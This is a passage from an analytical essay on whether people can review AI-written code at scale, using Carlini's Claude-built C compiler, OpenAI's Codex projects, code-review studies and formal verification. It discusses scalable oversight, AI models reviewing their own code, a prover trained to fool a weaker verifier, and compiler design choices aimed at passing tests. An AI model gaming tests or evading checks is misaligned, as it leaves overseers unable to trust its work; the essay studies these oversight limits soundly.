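Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read through the source code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he compared it to a competent textbook implementation that "a strong undergraduate team might build" early in a project. He saw nothing novel in it, and he thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests where a person would have looked for a more general solution. Carlini judged the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.

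So plenty of teams could have written this compiler, given time. At the made-up rate of 100 finished lines a day, it would take one person 1,000 working days, or over four years. COCOMO, a formula that Barry Boehm based on 63 past software projects, gives a much higher figure. Its simplest version, for small teams doing familiar work, is:

`person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05`

For 100,000 lines, that is about 302 person-months, or 25 years of one person's work. At $200,000 a year per programmer, the two estimates come to roughly $900,000 and $5 million, about 40 to 250 times what Carlini spent on Claude. A team of ten would need between five months and two and a half years, even if the work could be divided perfectly.

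This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The $20,000 excludes Carlini's time and the cost of the test suites and GCC. Programmers with the same help would also work faster. Still, correcting for these factors is unlikely to close a 40-fold gap.

It is less clear that Claude wrote the compiler from scratch. Lattner says the source code of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, was clearly in Claude's training data, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He finds it ridiculous to hold this against Claude, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang. That is a fair answer to a charge of cheating, but because Claude had seen this code, it should be compared with a human team that knows GCC and LLVM well. Such a team would need less time than one starting from a C textbook.

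Although the compiler was written faster and more cheaply than any person could have written it, it doesn't meet the speed-and-cost sense of "superhuman" because good programmers would write a better one. But Opus 4.6 is several releases old, so a current model would probably do better.

### More than anyone can read

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge an AI system's work even when the system is very capable. People usually justify it with the case of an AI whose actions have subtle properties that nobody can understand. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the more central case is an AI that does so many things that people don't have time to understand them all, even though they could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it.

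He argues that a company checking many actions has to decide how much human labour to spend on each, and won't spend anything like the whole project's budget on one. For the first really consequential AI systems, which may not be much smarter than people, he finds it implausible that a dangerous action would escape a check that used the entire budget, but very plausible that one would escape a check the company can afford. The size of the budget stops mattering only for actions so subtle that no budget would be enough to catch them.

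Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed data on several hundred programs and found that reviewing at 200 lines an hour or less was effective. At 200 lines an hour, reading Carlini's compiler once would take 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $50,000, two and a half times as much as writing it.

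Even at that speed, reviews missed up to half of the defects. The developers were also reviewing their own programs, and Oertel's participants were much slower on code they had never seen. An article on CMCrossroads about a large case study of code review says that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when given more than 200 lines at a time. It recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines per sitting, so the whole program would take at least 250 sittings.

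Ten people could share the reading and finish in little more than a week, but then nobody would have read the whole program. One of Shlegeris's readers asked what it would mean to understand a single left turn in a maze without knowing the whole route. The reply was that reviewing a change to a program does require some knowledge of the surrounding code and the change's purpose. Carlini found faults that checking single pieces, however carefully, would not have revealed. Some pairs of kernel files worked if his compiler handled only one of them but failed if it handled both. With 2,844 files, there are just over four million pairs.

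People could therefore evaluate the compiler, but they mostly won't. Whether it is superhuman, in the sense of being beyond human evaluation, depends on how much time we assume people have to read it.

### Review at work

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace with code writing by accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. AI agents have removed that advantage.

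The best data on what happened next come from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and took advantage of the fact that the firms adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but much of the gain never reached the finished software. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives figures from their November update, which covers 655 firms:

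| | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Two days before this post, Woodruff wrote that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it unread. He took that back because the typical firm in the data had moved people from writing code to reviewing it, and read it more thoroughly. But he adds that firms that pay for analytics of their own engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

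Reviewers aren't easily interchangeable. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm that hires more reviewers has to wait for them to learn it. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review improves only at its present pace, and 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will see the second number and make review look faster by doing less of it.

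In a survey of 377 engineers and managers (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*), 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it benefits if people think current review is inadequate.

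One OpenAI team made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of the team's product, about a million lines of code, in five months. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. They merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. That averages about 670 lines per pull request and 2,300 lines per engineer per day. Reading that much code at 200 lines an hour would have taken each engineer almost 12 hours a day, not counting code that Codex wrote and later deleted.

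### A model that reviews every change

OpenAI also has a model review every change to its internal code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted more missed faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the model to make the comments with the highest expected value:

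`P(right) × cost avoided − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm`

Suppose a comment takes 15 minutes to check, saves two hours if it is right and wastes another 30 minutes if it is wrong. On average, a comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 45 minutes, while one with a 10% chance wastes 30.

The model can search the whole codebase and run programs, which in OpenAI's tests helped it catch more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the changed lines. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer approved changes that later needed a bug fix.

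In this arrangement, the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so if it doesn't know that something is a mistake, it may both make the mistake and approve it. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing power, its ability to find known faults fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. They took the known faults from earlier reviews that people had confirmed, so the test can't show how many faults both people and the model had missed.

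It doesn't remove the need for human effort either. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) recalled several of the model's comments that seemed wrong until an hour's work showed the model was right. Some colleagues had also begun to treat the model's approval as proof that code was safe.

### Why people can read it at all

AI-written code is readable mainly because models learn to program from code that people wrote for each other. Carlini's compiler has the same main parts as compilers written by people and uses LLVM's names for some of its internal instructions, so Lattner could quickly see how it was organized.

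AI-written code differs from human code in measurable ways. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, and had AI models write versions from the programmers' descriptions. The AI versions had about half as many lines and half as many branches, and they were more alike in style. Human code had more of the problems that build up in old programs, while AI code more often had repetitive problems, such as inputs that the function never uses. Security scanners flagged more problems in the AI code in Python and Java, but fewer severe memory problems in C.

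The AI-written code was half as long, which may help readers, but some of that difference probably comes from the method. A one-sentence description rarely mentions details such as an old printer that once crashed the program, so a model that sees only the description can't include a check for it. The main comparison also used older models.

Whole programs can have the opposite problem and contain more code than they need. Carlini found that AI agents often write a new version of something the program already contains, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Lopopolo's team spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop" until they automated the cleanup. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches because they were too long. A reader may therefore have more functions to read, even if each one is shorter.

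### Will it stay readable?

One computer science teacher predicts that AI-written code won't stay readable. Chess and Go programs first imitated people, then trained against themselves and began to play moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. The teacher expects that models trained to make code work will also drop human habits such as clear names and tidy structure. Programmers would then study programs by observing their behavior, as physicists study nature, and ask an AI to make any changes.

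Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those of a less optimised model.

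The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier. The prover sometimes had to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and sometimes a wrong one that would fool it. After each round, the verifier learned from the solutions that had fooled it. By the end, the prover could no longer fool it, and people could judge the solutions meant to be correct about as well as before the training. But accuracy improved only half as much as with training for correct answers alone. The experiment shows that training for correct answers alone can make a model's output harder to read, but it covered one set of simple problems and no code, so it doesn't show that this has happened to programs.

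A practical difficulty with the prediction is that AI agents have to read code too, so an agent that writes tangled code makes its own later work harder. Each of Carlini's agents started every session with no memory of the last one, so he told them to keep detailed notes on the project. Lopopolo's team found that Codex did better with a rigid structure and "boring", well-documented technology. Lattner likewise thinks that AI makes well-organised programs easier to extend and turns badly organised ones into a mess faster.

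That is a good reason to expect some kind of order, but not necessarily one that suits people. Lopopolo says the code is meant to be legible to Codex first and doesn't always match human taste. The prediction seems most plausible for short programs that are scored only on speed and never need to change. There is little sign of it in large programs so far, and the templated style that Improta and colleagues measured is evidence against it.

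### Checking without a reader

Some checks work whether or not anyone can read the program. Fuzz testing, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd or random inputs and records when it crashes or hangs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) applied it to two versions of ten utility programs. The existing versions from software repositories had 19 separate faults of this kind, and the AI-written versions had 5. However, fuzz testing doesn't detect wrong answers if the program neither crashes nor hangs.

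A machine-checked proof can cover every input. People have rarely used such proofs for large programs because they take so much work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

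People need to read the statement that each proof establishes, but not the proof itself. For example, one proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run only one task at a time. The proof doesn't cover programs that use the same library with larger inputs or run several tasks at once.

People can also easily prove the wrong thing. Suppose the requirement for a sorting program is only that its output is always in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list is in order. The requirement also has to state that the output contains the same items as the input. A proof that the holiday program never has a memory error would be valid even if the program still paid employees to take minus five days off.

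The absence of memory errors means much the same in every program, so it is a good property to prove for 123 libraries at once. The right price for a holiday is defined differently at every company, and somebody there has to write the definition down. For a compiler, the natural requirement is that every translated program does what its C source says, but the official description of C runs to hundreds of pages. Requirements also tend to leave out failures that nobody expected. For example, someone could prove that a version of SQLite always returns the right rows, and one of its queries could still take two hours.
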